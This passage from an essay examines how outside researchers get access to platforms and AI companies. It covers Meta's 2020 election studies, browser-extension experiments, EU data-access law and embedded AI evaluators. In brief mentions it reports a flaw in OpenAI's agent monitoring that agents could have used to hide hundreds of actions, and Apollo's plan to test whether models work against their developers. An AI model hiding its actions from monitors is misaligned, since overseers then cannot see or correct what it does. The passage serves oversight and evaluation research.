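The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

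Meta also guided the order in which the 17 planned papers appeared. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. This choice had an innocent reason too, since experiments are the quickest to analyse. But the first headlines said that Facebook's algorithm didn't change people's beliefs, and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that the company's platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal *Science* thought he had overstated the findings.

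Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". That fairly describes how they analysed and wrote up their results, but not how they chose what to study. The same weakness would matter in a live testbed for AI, where a company that didn't want anyone to study whether its chatbot makes people dependent could call the experiment impractical, and outsiders couldn't judge whether that was true.

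### The feed that changed during the study

The most serious dispute arose a year later, when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The company called them "break-glass" measures. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported them, even though the changes affected the algorithm that the control group was using.

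Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

A rough calculation suggests that the usual algorithm probably filtered out some untrustworthy content even without the emergency measures. The chronological feed contained 68.8% more of this content, which means that the usual feed contained about 41% less. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall from 3 November onwards and didn't affect the chronological feed, they would have been in force for 51 of the experiment's 91 days and would have lowered the usual feed's average by about 13%. Without them, the usual feed would still have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological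 one. This is only an indication, because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently.

The result on attitudes is harder to interpret. If Facebook's ordinary algorithm makes people more hostile and the emergency version didn't, an experiment during the emergency could find no difference between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Readers would then wrongly conclude that the ordinary algorithm was harmless.

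Nobody outside Meta can settle this, because the full list of measures and dates isn't public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped write, that covers 12 of the 63 measures. Facebook stopped demoting posts about voter fraud on 30 November and relaxed some other measures in December, then brought them back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The share of untrustworthy news in Bagchi and colleagues' data stayed lower until 8 March, which doesn't closely match these dates. Other measures, or changes in the news itself, may explain some of the fall.

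According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results and said they had always described the findings more cautiously than Meta did. They also acknowledged, Heiss and Freiling report, that the emergency changes could have affected the results. Their paper had warned that the results might differ with another ranking system, but readers could not tell from that general warning that the algorithm being studied had changed halfway through.

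Researchers have also argued over who defined the measurements. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, who both worked on the project, rejected the charge that the academics had given Meta control over how they coded their variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate. Both points can be true. Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook program to classify people as liberal or conservative, and they compared its labels with people's own descriptions of their politics. That check is sensible, but another team still can't run the program on new users.

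Bagchi and colleagues observe that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, although researchers register their plans in advance. An AI company hosting experiments could fix this with fairly little effort by giving researchers a dated log of every change to the model, system prompt and filters. Researchers could then analyse the periods before and after each change separately. The company could still make emergency changes, as it should when users are in danger.

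### Experiments without the operator's help

Researchers can avoid asking a company's permission by changing content after it leaves the company's servers. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues did this on X with a browser extension that volunteers installed. When a volunteer opened the site, the extension intercepted the feed, and a language model scored posts for hostility towards the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes. The extension then moved the hostile posts up or down before the page appeared.

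About 1,250 people took part for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. This suggests that the lack of effects in the Facebook studies may not apply to every change in ranking. It doesn't contradict those studies, which used another platform and made less targeted changes to the feed. X had no say over the design, so the researchers could test an increase in hostile posts as well as a decrease.

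The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also uses a browser extension to apply its contestants' programs to volunteers' feeds on several social media sites. The organisers choose the entries, so a platform can't reject one that might make it look bad.

Extensions generally don't cover phone apps, though, and the one in the ChatGPT deactivation experiment didn't either. They can only read what the company sends to the page, and a redesign of the website can break them. On a chatbot's website, an extension could add a warning, hide a reply or show one from a different model. It couldn't change the company's model or memory feature, or read the conversations of people who hadn't installed it.

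Mock platforms give researchers more control. Yourfeed, a tool that Epstein and Lin described in 2022, shows participants a scrolling feed that looks like social media but contains posts the researchers chose. It records what people like and share and how long each post stays on their screen. Another team can rerun the same feed with new people. But the participants have no friends or history on the site and know they are in a study. Kirk and colleagues ran a close equivalent for chatbots, in which people talked to a model that the researchers ran themselves, and their trials have some of the same limits. POPROX avoids part of the problem by giving its subscribers a newsletter they want.

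Researchers who test a service from outside can also lose their accounts. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements from volunteers. AI companies' terms of service often forbid the probing that safety tests require, and a company can suspend an account when it detects an attempt to provoke harmful replies.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for doing this research. To apply the second promise, someone has to decide who counts as a genuine researcher, and the paper suggests that an independent body could do this so that companies can't favour friendly researchers. These protections would help someone who wants to send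 a chatbot thousands of dangerous prompts, but they wouldn't provide logs of other people's conversations or let a researcher assign users to different versions of the chatbot.

### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to open internal data to researchers who are studying risks to society in the EU, once a national authority has vetted them. These risks include harm to users' mental wellbeing and to minors, so a study of emotional dependence could qualify.

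On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to get this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, so researchers can't rely on them as of late 2026.

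Claude and companion apps such as Character.AI aren't covered in this way. A chatbot without web search might not count as a search engine, however many people use it, which could leave out some of the apps whose users are most likely to become dependent. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) predicts that other assistants that search the web will be covered next.

It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the law covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to its search function. A long conversation about a divorce may never trigger a search, so it might not be covered. But the Commission says it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026).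 Researchers will probably learn what the law excludes when OpenAI refuses a request.

Heiss and Freiling cite early findings, mostly from 2024, that social media platforms interpreted the eligibility rules for researcher access narrowly and delayed or rejected applications without a clear reason. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025), in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, argue that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partially even when everyone agrees on the rules.

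Even full compliance with Article 40 wouldn't create a live testbed, because it lets researchers see data but not change the service. They could count how often heavy users talk about loneliness, but couldn't randomly assign half of them a less warm chatbot. The most useful request might be for records of the company's own experiments. Researchers' right of access covers information about how platforms select and test their algorithms, and an A/B test that a company ran to increase engagement could also contain evidence of harm.

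### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company would do the same.

Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, work laptops, office space and internal tool access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built, but METR can publicly disagree with a removal. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Groups at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosafety organisation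 SecureBio, need permission to publish.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for that work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory they assess. The group is right to worry, because a firm that could lose a valuable customer has a reason to soften a bad report.

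OpenAI had tried a limited version before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't reveal what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes.

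On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

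The rule about conversations matters because evaluators, like the academics at Meta, may not know what to ask for. In October, OpenAI fired three employees. Two said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who fear for their jobs will volunteer less. In 2023 Wagner suggested legal protection for company researchers who speak openly to academics, and the case for it is stronger now.

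These evaluators' published plans mostly concern the models and the companies' safeguards. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training encourages models to work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. None of the four organisations appears to have permission to run an experiment on ChatGPT's users. The agreements are still useful to anyone planning a shared testbed, because they contain publication terms that a leading AI company has accepted.

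### What another team can repeat

Access also determines whether anyone can check a result after publication. Another team can rerun a public benchmark suite for as long as the model remains available.

Nobody can rerun a past month of user traffic. The company may still have the messages, but it can't recreate the users' reactions, which depended on the product and the news at the time. The table shows which checks are still possible for different kinds of study.

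| Study | What another team can repeat | What it can't repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benchmark suite | The whole test, if the model is still available | Tests of withdrawn models |
| Replay of public conversations, such as WildChat | New replies to the same messages | The comparison with a company's private traffic |
| Browser-extension experiment | The same program with new volunteers | The original feeds |
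| Meta's election studies | Analysis of the de-identified data | The feeds of autumn 2020, or tests on the raw data |
| A company's internal A/B test | Nothing without the company's help | The original test |

Nyhan and colleagues deposited their de-identified data with an academic archive, which lets others look for mistakes in the analysis. The archive doesn't help with problems in the data themselves, such as an unreported change to the feed. Bagchi and colleagues could investigate such a change only because Meta had released a separate dataset, which the company hadn't updated since 2022.

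Munger goes further in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, arguing that platforms change too quickly for such experiments to be replicated, so even a very precise estimate may have little bearing on the platform a few years later. He would rather have regulators make companies measure and disclose their own effects. That would produce timelier results, but the company would again be reporting on itself, and somebody would have to check its figures.

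Embedded evaluators could do some of that checking. A company could let them rerun its analysis of an A/B test on the original logs, without releasing the logs outside the company, and compare the log of product changes with what the company reported. That would catch errors and selective reporting. To find out whether the effect was specific to the month of the test, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with new users, preferably on another company's chatbot.
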